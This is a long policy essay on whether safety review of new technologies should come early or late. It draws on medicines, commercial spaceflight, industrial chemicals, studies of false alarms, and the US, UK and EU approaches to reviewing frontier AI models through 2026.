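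The historian Dagomar Degroot (2023), in *One Small Step for Man, One Giant Leap for Moon Microbes*, contrasts the record of the Apollo quarantine with what NASA told the public about its safeguards. He concludes that the kind of microbes that seemed most likely to live on the Moon would probably have infected the crew and escaped into the Pacific and from the laboratory. In a passage quoted by IFLScience, he writes that the quarantine "looked like a success only because it was not needed". According to Scientific American, NASA isolated the crews of Apollo 11, 12 and 14 for 21 days and dropped the practice starting with Apollo 15.

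The quarantine laboratory might not have existed without the committee, which also identified the danger from the dust more than a year before the landing. The committee had a say in when people and rocks could leave quarantine, but it couldn't make NASA redesign the capsule or postpone the flight. The reviewers started early enough to find the faults, but to get them fixed they would have needed power over the mission while its design could still change.

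## What happened where the law waited?

American law has often let people sell something new first and reviewed its safety later. Until 1938, companies could sell medicines that nobody had tested. Congress didn't pass a general law on industrial chemicals until 1976, and the FAA still can't write most safety rules to protect people who ride on private spacecraft. In spaceflight, companies have learned something useful from the delay, though outsiders have learned much less. With medicines, the delay mainly led to deaths, and with chemicals, it left tens of thousands of substances in use that no regulator had reviewed.

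### Medicines

In 1937 sulfanilamide was a valuable treatment for streptococcal infections, and patients had safely taken it as a tablet or powder for some time. That June a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company in Tennessee reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid. The company's chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze (Ballentine 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). The company's laboratory checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. From early September the company sent out 633 shipments of the mixture under the name Elixir Sulfanilamide.

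The elixir made patients' kidneys fail. It killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. Many of the children had only had sore throats.

The elixir's danger could have been discovered before these deaths. Medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys, and a few simple animal tests would have shown that the mixture was lethal. Most people who dealt with the existing food and drug law, which dated from 1906, thought it obsolete, and a bill to replace it had stalled in Congress. Other untested medicines were already causing deaths and blindness.

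Selling a toxic medicine was legal at the time. The FDA could seize the elixir only because its name implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. If the company had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal power to recover it. The FDA assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to the search. They checked thousands of order slips and questioned the company's 200 salesmen, and one inspector found a bottle on a patient's grave. Together with local officials, they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. If the recovered elixir had killed people at the same rate as those six gallons, about 4,000 more would have died.

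The FDA's staff were very useful even though the agency had little power, which is a good argument for setting up a review body early. But the agency heard about the elixir only in mid-October, from a doctor in New York, after people had died. An agency with the power to demand safety tests could have prevented all the deaths.

About eight months later, on 25 June 1938, President Roosevelt signed a law requiring manufacturers to prove to the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. According to the FDA's *Part II*, the public outcry pushed the stalled bill through Congress and reshaped its rules on drugs.

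The new review helped against a danger nobody had predicted when Congress created it. Thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe from the late 1950s, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children whose mothers had taken it. When an American company applied to sell it in 1960, the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better evidence of safety. Her early doubts were about the quality of the company's data and possible nerve damage, and she had no evidence of birth defects when she first held the drug back. Ballentine, writing for the FDA's own magazine, credits the 1938 law with sparing the United States a disaster like those in Germany and England.

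Kelsey didn't have to know what thalidomide would do, because the company had to show that it was safe. Her case weakens the argument that reviewers can't examine a danger before anyone knows what form it will take. Requiring companies to show safety can also delay harmless drugs, and economists have tried to measure how much such delays harm patients.

Thalidomide also helped another pending bill to pass. Under the 1938 law, a company could start selling a drug if the FDA raised no objection within a set time. The Drug Amendments of 1962 required the FDA to approve a drug before it could be sold, and required companies to prove that it was effective as well as safe. The disaster influenced when Congress acted more than what the new law required. Thalidomide was an effective sedative, so requiring proof that it worked would not have stopped it.

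### The learning period in spaceflight

Congress chose to wait on commercial human spaceflight. In June 2004 the privately built SpaceShipOne carried a pilot into space. A law passed that December gave the government authority over the safety of people on board such craft, but barred it from using most of that authority for eight years. This "learning period" was due to end in 2012. Congress has extended it several times, first to 2015, then to 2023 and most recently to 1 January 2028, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026).

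The bar never applied to the safety of people on the ground, which the FAA protects through launch licences. The agency can also set rules for the crew, because a pilot who passes out could endanger the public. It requires operators to provide life support, smoke detection and fire suppression, and to complete a test flight before they take passengers. But it doesn't certify that a vehicle is safe to ride in.

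Congress asked the research organisation RAND to study whether the industry was ready for regulation. The resulting report, *Assessing the Readiness for Human Commercial Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (Ligor, Miller and colleagues, 2023), explains why lawmakers waited. They feared that early rules would discourage new designs and hold back a young industry, and they wanted companies to have time to find out how safe different designs were. Under the 2004 law, rules should not "stifle technology development", but they must evolve as the industry matures and the public comes to expect more safety.

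Waiting is also easier to defend because the passengers, unlike the patients who took the elixir, are warned that they are taking a risk. Before they pay, the operator must tell them in writing that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe. It must also describe the known hazards and the safety record of earlier craft, and get their written consent.

As an exception to the learning period, the FAA can restrict a design feature or operating practice that has killed or seriously injured someone on board, or that has contributed to an event with a high risk of doing so. The agency must describe the incident that justifies the restriction. It can therefore act after a close call, but not just because its engineers think a part looks dangerous.

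On 31 October 2014, Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke apart during a test flight over California, killing the copilot and seriously injuring the pilot. As of 2023, this was the only event to have met the conditions of the exception. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates such accidents, sent the FAA eight recommendations. The FAA revised its procedures for inspections and waivers, and an outside standards organisation formed a committee on commercial spaceflight. But the FAA issued no new rules on passenger safety, and in November 2015 Congress extended the learning period by about eight years.

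An exception for accidents doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. The public reaction may matter more than the wording of the law. The victims in 2014 were two professional test pilots, which may help explain why there was much less pressure for new rules than in 1937.

### How to tell when an industry is ready

If a government waits, it needs some way to decide when to stop. In 2015 Congress asked for measures that "might indicate readiness" for a new safety system, and in 2017 the FAA proposed three groups of indicators:

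- **The industry:** whether people fly for adventure, for work or simply to get somewhere; how many companies carry them; and whether there is evidence of unsafe operations, trouble attracting customers or reluctance among insurers.
- **Its own safety efforts:** whether companies record possible causes of accidents, share safety data, agree on common standards and let a third party check that they follow them.
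- **The government:** whether the FAA has enough expertise and the legal authority to regulate.

The FAA set no targets for these indicators. Several people told Ligor and colleagues that the indicators were vague, perhaps deliberately, and most of those involved had shown little interest in committing to specific targets. One indicator was the status of the learning period itself. Taken literally, this indicator is circular, because the end of the learning period would be a sign that the government was more ready to end it.

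Another indicator is whether companies agree on safety standards. Congress may take agreement as a sign that the industry is ready for regulation, so a company that dislikes regulation has a reason to delay agreeing. But companies also have good reasons to prevent accidents, which would scare away customers. Progress may instead be slow because the companies' vehicles differ greatly and some of the companies are struggling to survive.

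Ligor and colleagues could not check the companies' safety practices because the companies treat this information as confidential. So after 18 years of a period meant for learning, official reviewers still couldn't find out how much the companies had learned about safety. Some knowledge spreads when engineers change jobs, but neither the FAA nor the industry had a systematic way to collect data for the indicators. The RAND team recommended finding a way to collect and analyse safety data without revealing companies' secrets. Congress could have required this in 2004 without restricting anyone's design.

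The team also recommended letting the learning period expire, continuing work on voluntary standards, setting up committees to advise on rules and giving the FAA more resources. The FAA had paid for the study, but the team did not recommend any particular safety rule or a date for one. It rejected the idea that a whole industry is either ready or not. Some of the people it interviewed thought that rules on fire suppression, emergency exits and seat restraints would be a reasonable start, but that detailed rules on vehicle design would be a mistake because designs were still changing.

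One government official asked, "How do you regulate something that does not exist yet?" Ligor and colleagues reply that at least some engineering research contradicts the assumption that a machine must be finished before its safety standards can be set. They do not settle how far this applies to spacecraft.

The learning period has also made it harder to build a competent regulator. An official told the team that the FAA struggled to prioritize passenger safety when nobody knew whether Congress would extend the bar again. For 2023, Congress gave the agency's space office $37.9 million, nearly $5 million less than the Department of Transportation had requested. Industry advisers later argued for waiting longer because, they said, the FAA lacked the money and staff to take on passenger safety. If a government doesn't fund a regulator while it waits, people can make the same argument before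 every deadline.

The FAA told Congress in September 2023 that it and the industry were ready to develop a new system. In April 2025, a committee the agency had set up to gather the industry's advice disagreed. It found no urgent need for a new system because the industry "remains in an early development phase". The bar is still in force as of November 2026, though Congress could extend it again or let it lapse.

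Rules would not take effect as soon as the bar ends. In 2024 the FAA estimated that final rules would take effect around April 2028 if Congress didn't extend the bar. Congress then extended it. If the agency still needs three or four years after the bar ends, the first rules might not take effect until 2031 or later.

The FAA's *U.S. Human Space Flight Safety Record* (2025) lists 60 flights with people on board by five private vehicles up to December 2025, double the total in October 2022. Only one of them, a 2014 flight of SpaceShipTwo, killed or seriously injured anyone, and no paying passenger has died.

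This is a fairly good record for a new kind of vehicle, but 60 flights are too few to show how safe the vehicles are. With one such failure in 60 flights, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 0.1% to about 9% per flight. The accident rate for scheduled airlines is below one in 100,000. Also, 19 of the flights used SpaceX's Dragon or Boeing's Starliner, which had to meet NASA's own safety requirements because they carry its astronauts. The good results of those flights are little evidence of what happens without a safety reviewer.

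Waiting has let companies try very different designs, including a winged craft that fires its rocket after an aircraft drops it and a capsule that rides on top of a rocket. The case for waiting is stronger here than it was for medicines, because passengers are few and have agreed to the risk, and the public on the ground is protected separately. That case will weaken if spaceflight becomes ordinary transport, and the FAA has said that the government will then probably need to regulate it. Some people also worry that a serious accident would lead to hurried rules.

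### Chemicals that were already in use

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to look for "unreasonable risks" from industrial chemicals and regulate them where necessary. It didn't cover products such as foods, medicines and pesticides, which had their own laws. The act exempted, or "grandfathered", more than 62,000 chemicals that American companies were already using and gave the EPA no clear duty to review them, according to Paley Rothman's *Historic Amendments to Toxic Chemicals Law Enacted*. The 1938 drug law had also required proof of safety only for new drugs.

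The exemption had a practical reason. Nobody could have tested 62,000 substances at once, and banning them until they were tested would have shut down much of American industry. More products come into use with every year of waiting, as one would expect from Collingridge's dilemma. A licensing law for AI would face the same problem with models that people already use.

The exemption also changes who gains from delay. A company that needs approval before it can sell has a reason to provide good evidence quickly. The maker of an existing product can keep selling it during the review, so it may benefit from delay, and the regulator has to collect the evidence and defend its decision in court. In 1989 the EPA banned most uses of asbestos, which doctors had known for decades to cause cancer, but a federal court overturned most of the ban two years later.

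Grandfathering can also protect old substances from competition. A company that invents a safer chemical has to send it through a review that the older, more dangerous one never underwent.

People learned about the risks of some chemicals before the law changed. In a primer published by the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, Denison describes studies that linked certain chemicals to chronic diseases and found many of them in people's bodies. Unlike space passengers, these people hadn't agreed to take a risk, and they often didn't know they were exposed. The core of the law stayed the same for 40 years, so the EPA had little power to act on these findings.

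Congress finally changed the 1976 law in June 2016. The EPA now has to evaluate existing chemicals and meet enforceable deadlines. Under the old law, a company could generally start making a new chemical if the agency didn't act within 90 days. Now the agency must first decide whether the chemical is safe, much as the FDA has had to approve each new drug since 1962. Companies also pay fees towards the cost of this work, as Toxic-Free Future's *An abbreviated guide to the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety* (2026) explains. The group, which campaigns for stricter rules, still expects slow progress and complains of loopholes.

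Progress will be slow. The law requires the EPA to have at least 20 evaluations of high-priority chemicals under way at a time and normally allows three years for each. At that minimum rate, the agency would finish about seven a year and need about 9,000 years to evaluate all 62,000 chemicals. Many of them are no longer in use, and most will probably never need a full evaluation, but the EPA still has to work out which ones do.

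## How often are early warnings wrong?

People can cite Elixir Sulfanilamide to argue for early review, or the fear of recombinant DNA to argue against it. A few researchers have tried counting cases instead of picking them. Their results differ widely, mostly because they started from different lists of cases.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases in which someone had claimed that a government overreacted to a health or environmental risk. They found the cases by searching the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and by interviewing experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the cases came from four works. One of these, the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest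 Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, is a source for 28 of the 88.

Hansen and Tickner accepted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had taken some measure against the suspected risk, such as a ban or a warning label, and later evidence gave "high confidence" (at least 67%) that the risk didn't exist. They relied on reviews by international bodies where they could, then on national agencies, then on journal articles. They sorted the cases as follows:

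- 28 were real risks.
- 32 were unresolved.
- 11 were alarms on which no regulator had acted.
- 7 were cases where the critics had considered only some of the dangers.
- 6 were trade-offs, in which acting against one risk could create another.
- 4 were false alarms.

Four false alarms out of 88 cases is about 4.5%, but this isn't the rate at which warnings prove false, because the list contains only cases that critics had singled out. It omits warnings so plainly right that nobody disputed them, as well as needless restrictions that nobody wrote about. Calculating the rate would require the total number of warnings that regulators acted on. Four false alarms would be 0.4% of a thousand such warnings and 40% of ten. The study does show that many of the critics' examples are poor.

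The result also depends on how strictly a false alarm is defined. Unresolved cases don't count, so if all 32 turned out to be harmless and regulators had acted on each, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 36, or 41%. *Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007) criticised an earlier version of the study for calling some risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, the study treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true and statistical associations as causes. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently, but they are confident that few would turn out to be false alarms.

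Some of Hansen and Tickner's decisions look generous to the regulators. Critics say that the United States stopped building nuclear plants out of an exaggerated fear of accidents and burned more fossil fuel as a result. They answer that these critics ignore radioactive waste and the high cost of nuclear electricity. Waste is a danger, but high cost isn't, and it has no bearing on whether people were too afraid of accidents.

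People can also mistake a correct warning for a false alarm. If a government acts in time, the harm doesn't happen, and people may later conclude that there was never any danger. The critics' list of overreactions includes the ozone layer and acid rain, which Hansen and Tickner classed as real risks.

### The four that were false

In January 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, killing one. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. Officials suspended the programme in December, after about 40 million people had received the vaccine, because vaccinated people were developing Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, more often than others. The feared epidemic never came. The government spent over $100 million on the programme and about as much again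 on the resulting lawsuits.

One of the government's advisers had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. The head of the Center for Disease Control and a few others thought that distribution would then take too long. They had some reason to worry, because in 1957 only about a quarter of the doses had reached people before massive outbreaks began. The dispute over safety review is the same, and in this case preparing early and acting later would have been right. Some evidence supported that approach even at the time. British researchers had given the virus to six volunteers, and only four developed symptoms, all minor.

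The other three false alarms did less damage. The United States required a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin in 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats, apparently by a mechanism that doesn't operate in people. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had more corn planted in case a crop disease returned. It did return, but caused much less harm than the year before.

The fourth case, food irradiation, is the closest to a pre-launch review. Irradiation kills bacteria in food. In 1968 the FDA withdrew permission to use it on canned bacon after animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. The agency then approved no new uses until the early 1980s. Later reviews found irradiated food safe for consumers. Hansen and Tickner think the delay did consumers little harm, since clean factories and kitchens can also prevent food poisoning. They seem to understate the harm, because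 food poisoning was still costing the United States up to $5.3 billion a year by one 1993 estimate. Irradiation might have prevented some of it, although many consumers didn't want to buy irradiated food.

### Counting from the warnings

The sociologist Allan Mazur started from warnings rather than complaints about them. According to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book in Resources, he examined an earlier researcher's collection of 31 public controversies over health and technology from 1948 to 1971. He judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 (42%) false.

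This is a better estimate of how often warnings are wrong, but it rests on only 31 cases. Even if they were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 59%. They weren't random, since each warning had to attract enough attention to become a controversy. It is also hard to judge whether a warning was wrong. The review of Mazur's book calls the 1959 American scare over a weedkiller on cranberries a false alarm, but Hansen and Tickner, writing more than fifty years after the scare, list it as unresolved.

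Mazur also looked for signs that a warning was true. Warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were right more often than those from government officials or campaigners, and isolated warnings were right more often than those that arrived amid other scares. The amount of press coverage made no difference. These are only tendencies. Leading scientists, for instance, raised the largely misplaced fear of recombinant DNA.

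People sometimes use the European Environment Agency's case histories to argue that missed warnings are far more common than false alarms. According to edie, the first volume of the agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001, has 14 case studies, and in every one people ignored a correct warning or acted on it too late. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable. The second volume added Hansen and Tickner's chapter to fill this gap, though most of the volume's cases are still missed warnings.

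These histories are good evidence that ignoring early warnings can do great harm. They can't show how often warnings are wrongly ignored, because the editors chose cases in which the warning had been right. Hansen and Tickner nevertheless conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings. Nobody has counted the two in the same way, so their conclusion is a guess, though it may be correct.

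Critics see precaution as a blunt instrument for killing off new technologies, as the Cambridge Network puts it. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* attributes much of the opposition to vested interests and to scientists who demand very strong evidence of harm. That may explain why some people object, but it doesn't answer the objection that precaution has drawbacks.

### What stricter review cost in medicines

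Economists have measured these losses most thoroughly for medicines. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) studied the 1962 law that required American companies to prove that a new drug worked. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with a new active ingredient each year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 each year from 1963 to 1970.

The number of new drugs might have fallen even without the law, so Peltzman built a simple model using data from 1948 to 1962. It predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The model implied that companies would have kept introducing about 41 a year without the law. Peltzman blamed the law for the entire difference between that figure and the actual number.

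Losing 25 drugs a year probably did harm, since new drugs don't seem to have all been useless. If advertising had been fooling doctors into prescribing useless drugs before 1962, sales of new drugs should have dropped as the doctors learned better, but they didn't. Hospitals, which often had expert committees to choose their drugs, bought the new ones slowly at first but had nearly caught up with other buyers after four years. Peltzman concluded that the law cost patients $330 million to $400 million a year more than it saved them, equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on prescriptions.

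Economists soon debated the estimate, starting with a comment by McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975). One obvious problem is that the model counts the effects of anything else that changed after 1962, such as greater caution among companies after thalidomide, as effects of the law. A comparison with Britain partly corrects for this. By 1966–71 American companies were introducing only 34% as many new drugs as the model predicted. The number of new drugs in America relative to Britain had fallen to 46% of its earlier level, which suggests a smaller but still large effect. Peltzman thought the British comparison understated the damage, because British companies also sold in the United States and might drop a drug that couldn't meet the American rules.

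The study is less useful for deciding whether to have a safety reviewer at all. The FDA had been reviewing the safety of new drugs since 1938, so Peltzman measured the cost of making an existing review stricter. He also left the law's effects on safety to a separate work. The study is still good evidence that a demanding review can stop many useful products with hardly anyone noticing, because patients don't know about drugs that nobody developed.

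### How strict should a reviewer be?

*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) estimates how strict drug approval should be for different diseases. Drug trials conventionally allow a 2.5% chance that a drug with no effect will pass. The paper puts the best figure at about 24 to 28% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has no good treatment. For prostate cancer, which is much less deadly on average, it puts the figure at 1.2 to 1.5%, which would make the usual standard slightly too lax.

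The difference comes from how much harm patients suffer when a drug that works is not approved. In the working-paper version, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) rate harm per patient on a scale where 1 means death. They put the harm from a useless drug's side effects at 0.07. The harm from failing to approve a drug that works is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer, ten times as much, but only 0.05 for prostate cancer.

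They also assumed that half the drugs tested would work. If 60% of drugs for pancreatic cancer worked, the best figure would rise from 27.9% to 51.2%. But companies might respond to such a lenient test by submitting weaker drugs, which would lower the share that worked. The model doesn't allow for this, or for some drugs having much worse side effects than others.

The same reasoning applies to any safety review. Suppose a reviewer has to decide whether to stop a project and can't wait for more information. The table shows how strong the evidence of danger has to be before stopping is the better choice. An entry of 9 means the evidence must be at least nine times as likely to turn up if the project is dangerous as if it is safe.

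| Share of projects that are dangerous | A missed danger costs the same as a false alarm | It costs 10 times as much | It costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 99 | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 99.9 | 9.99 |

Each entry is the number of safe projects for every dangerous one, divided by how many times as bad it is to miss a danger as to stop a safe project. The top row has nine safe projects for each dangerous one, so the entry is 9 if the two mistakes are equally bad and 0.09 if missing a danger is 100 times as bad. When an entry is below 1, the reviewer should stop the project unless there is evidence that it is safe. At 0.09, that evidence would have to be at least 11 times as likely for a safe project as for a dangerous one, which is a case for licensing. When the entry is 99, the reviewer should let projects go ahead unless the evidence against them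 is very strong.

A review can be worthwhile even if most of its warnings are false. Suppose 1% of projects are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of those but also 5% of the safe ones. About 85% of its warnings will be false. But the test is 18 times as likely to flag a dangerous project as a safe one, so the reviewer should act on a warning if missing a danger does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, though not if the two mistakes are equally harmful.

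Mazur's figures show 13 false warnings for every 18 true ones. At that ratio, acting on every warning would be worthwhile if a missed danger did, on average, at least 0.72 times as much harm as a false alarm.

### A technology with no track record

The FDA has reviewed thousands of drugs, so it can estimate how many will work and how serious its mistakes will be. Nobody can make such estimates for the first project of a new kind. Mazur's 42% comes from controversies more than fifty years ago over things like pesticides and drugs, and there is no particular reason to expect the same rate for an AI model or a particle collider.

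The counts are more useful for learning how to limit the harm from false alarms. Saccharin stayed on sale with a warning label, so the mistake about it did much less harm than a ban would have. When scientists found in the 1970s that nitrites in bacon could form cancer-causing chemicals, American regulators still allowed nitrites because they prevent botulism, but required producers to use less and add a form of vitamin C. Within a year of the start of monitoring, nearly all bacon was free of measurable amounts of those chemicals. A reviewer can make this kind of compromise only if there is a way to make the project safer without stopping it.

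The chance of danger is harder to deal with. If one expert puts it at 0.1% and another at 10%, the evidence needed to justify stopping the project differs by a factor of 111, even if they agree on how bad each mistake would be.

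## What has happened with AI?

Governments began to set up reviewers for AI in 2023. At the time, even people who wanted to license the most capable models accepted that existing ones did not yet seem to pose severe risks. The first model to alarm the US government into action appeared in April 2026. The years between are the closest thing to a real test of the two positions on timing, although the United States fully followed neither. It founded a reviewer early, gave it little money and no power to block anything, and then improvised that power once officials were worried.

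### How long it took to set up a reviewer

Britain acted first, announcing a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023. In November it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025). By June 2024 the institute was testing a new model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before its release.

The American AI safety institute grew out of President Biden's order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let the institute test their models, and by October, American and British testers had examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release.

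The European Union passed a law, the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021. During the negotiations, lawmakers added duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The act entered into force in August 2024. A year later, these developers had to start documenting their models, and developers of the most powerful ones also had to assess and reduce serious risks. The act set August 2026 as the date when the Commission could start enforcing these duties. A developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before releasing a general-purpose model, but can be penalised for failing to meet the duties.

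| What was set up | Decision | Start of work | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | April 2023 | By June 2024 | At most 14 months |
| US institute | October 2023 | By October 2024 | About 12 months |
| EU duties for developers | August 2024 | August 2025 | 12 months |
| EU power to enforce them | August 2024 | August 2026 | 24 months |

The EU figures start when the act entered into force. Counting from the Commission's proposal would add 40 months.

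A government can evidently get a small team of testers working in about a year if developers cooperate, while a law with penalties takes much longer. If the United States had founded its institute only after the alarm of April 2026 and taken as long as it did the first time, its first pre-release test would have come around April 2027. An alarmed government might have moved faster. Britain needed only seven months after formally founding its institute, but its taskforce had already been hiring. The United States could also have relied on British testers in the meantime.

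These times only measure how long it took to run a first test, which is not the same as being competent. The EU's enforcement team still had only 36 people in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

### From Mythos to the June order

Anthropic let only a handful of partners use Mythos when it announced the model in early April 2026, though no official had ordered the company to hold it back. That gave the government some time to act, so the speed of its later response matters less than it seems to. Had Anthropic put Mythos on general sale that week, an order signed eight weeks later would have done little about the release.

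Around that time, the White House removed Collin Burns, the new director of the American testing centre (by then called CAISI), four days into the job. The Washington Post reported that this happened after officials realised Burns had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, took over.

In May CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and the Commerce Department said it had renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements cover joint research and testing before and after release. Later that month the department removed, without explanation, the section of its website about the three new agreements, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports.

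The administration was also working on an executive order. A May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order President Trump signed on 2 June allowed up to 30 days. Both versions ruled out compulsory licensing, Tech Policy Press noted, so the main concession to industry was the shorter wait.

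The text of the White House order has several features that summaries tend to leave out:

- The government helps to choose the "trusted partners" who get a model after the 30 days. Public release may come much later.
- A model that was mediocre at hacking but good at helping people make a biological weapon would not qualify, because the tests cover only cyber skills.
- The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the civilian cybersecurity agency lead the work. The Commerce Department has a consulting role, through the standards institute that houses CAISI, and the order never mentions CAISI itself.
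- The ban on licensing applies to what "this section" authorises. It takes away none of the powers that other laws already give the government.

The last point explains how the Commerce Department could use export controls ten days later to block Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable.

CAISI was hardly involved in the decision. It seems to have tested the model a few days before Anthropic had to take it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical abilities, but Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Some of the same people then pressed the department to reopen access. The government therefore had a competent reviewer and the power to block a model, but made little use of the reviewer when deciding how to use that power.

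Supporters of early review usually assume that officials will listen to an expert body if one exists. The export controls show that officials don't always listen. They don't show that the tests were useless, since the British institute also can't block a model and appears to have more influence over its government.

### Control over releases, and a secret framework

The government had already asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. By mid-July it was deciding which companies could use the newest models, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had made those choices themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't give approvals for private companies' releases.

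Developers found this hard to plan for. Some people in the industry even wished for a return to the kind of regulation Biden had favoured, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). This is some evidence that waiting doesn't spare companies the burden of regulation. A government with no procedure ready may act anyway, and companies can't prepare for rules that officials invent and impose in the same week.

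The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and they nearly met the deadline. On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). CBS News reported that the White House had still not published it by 10 September. In October, Conner (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* and asked which models the framework covered and who was allowed to read it.

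A columnist at Semafor thinks the secrecy is less sinister than it looks, because the science is too young for there to be much to hide. He compares AI to the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which became safe only after decades of accidents, research and regulation. He thinks the framework mainly gives the government early notice of what is coming, and that the government has good reasons to keep anything it learns about cyberattacks private. He concedes that people who fear losing control of AI can't accept learning from accidents.

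He is probably right that some test results should stay secret, but there seems to be less reason for the government not to publish which models need testing, how long the testing takes and what happens after a bad result. Secrecy also worries Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI. He says that classified testing is more likely to turn into compulsory licensing, and that a civilian agency working mostly in the open would guard against this (quoted in thezvi, 2026, *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*).

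Companies may also feel that they have to take part. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a note to clients, warns that a developer who stays out could be at a disadvantage in winning federal contracts. According to the Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Emil Michael, a vice chair of the president's new AI task force, has said more bluntly that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that didn't "cooperate". The institute, which favours limited government, objects that no statute or published threshold specifies when this might happen.

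On 29 September the heads of several large AI companies signed a 308-word agreement at the White House. They promised internal controls on their models, internal teams to check those controls, outside auditors, and a committee of independent directors to read the auditors' reports. Trump called these promises "morally binding", but nothing enforces them (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, said that the agreement was no substitute for law and that new generations of models now came only weeks apart (Los Angeles Times, *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*, 2026).

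The agreement did have some effect. By early December the president's task force had told developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month.

### The American reviewer in November 2026

By November the centre had a new name, CAISSI, but no permanent head. Fall had resigned after about three months, and the director of its parent institute was also running the centre. Its regular budget was $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). A loan from a federal technology fund brought the total for 2026 to about $15 million, which explains why Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times as much funding, while the Associated Press reports about eight times. The British institute also has more than three times the staff.

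The centre does have very good people, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on making models follow human intentions. But the documents that Anthropic and OpenAI published about Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6 list several weaknesses found by British testers and none found by the American centre. This is weak evidence about the quality of the centre's work, because it may have reported its findings in confidence. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments, and by August members of Congress were asking why.

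Safety testing is also getting harder. Sayash Kapoor, who with Arvind Narayanan argued for investigating AI's risks before restricting it, told the Associated Press that there is no standard way to test AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. A tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight will miss any serious mistake it made along the way.

Congress has never formally authorised the centre, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports. An administration can therefore rename it, change its purpose or remove its director without Congress's approval. In June, a House committee tried to raise its funding to nearly $100 million a year, but a procedural rule capped the bill at $20 million. More than two years after the centre was founded, and two months after Mythos, its supporters still couldn't get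 it the budget its British counterpart already had.

This weakens a common argument for waiting, which is that money and authority will follow once a danger is plain. The danger did get the government's attention, but the government turned to agencies that already had money and power, and to the president's advisers.

### What state laws require

Three states have passed laws on frontier models, starting with California. Senator Scott Wiener's office describes the California law's main provisions in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*. The start dates and deadlines below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the details of the Illinois audits come from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

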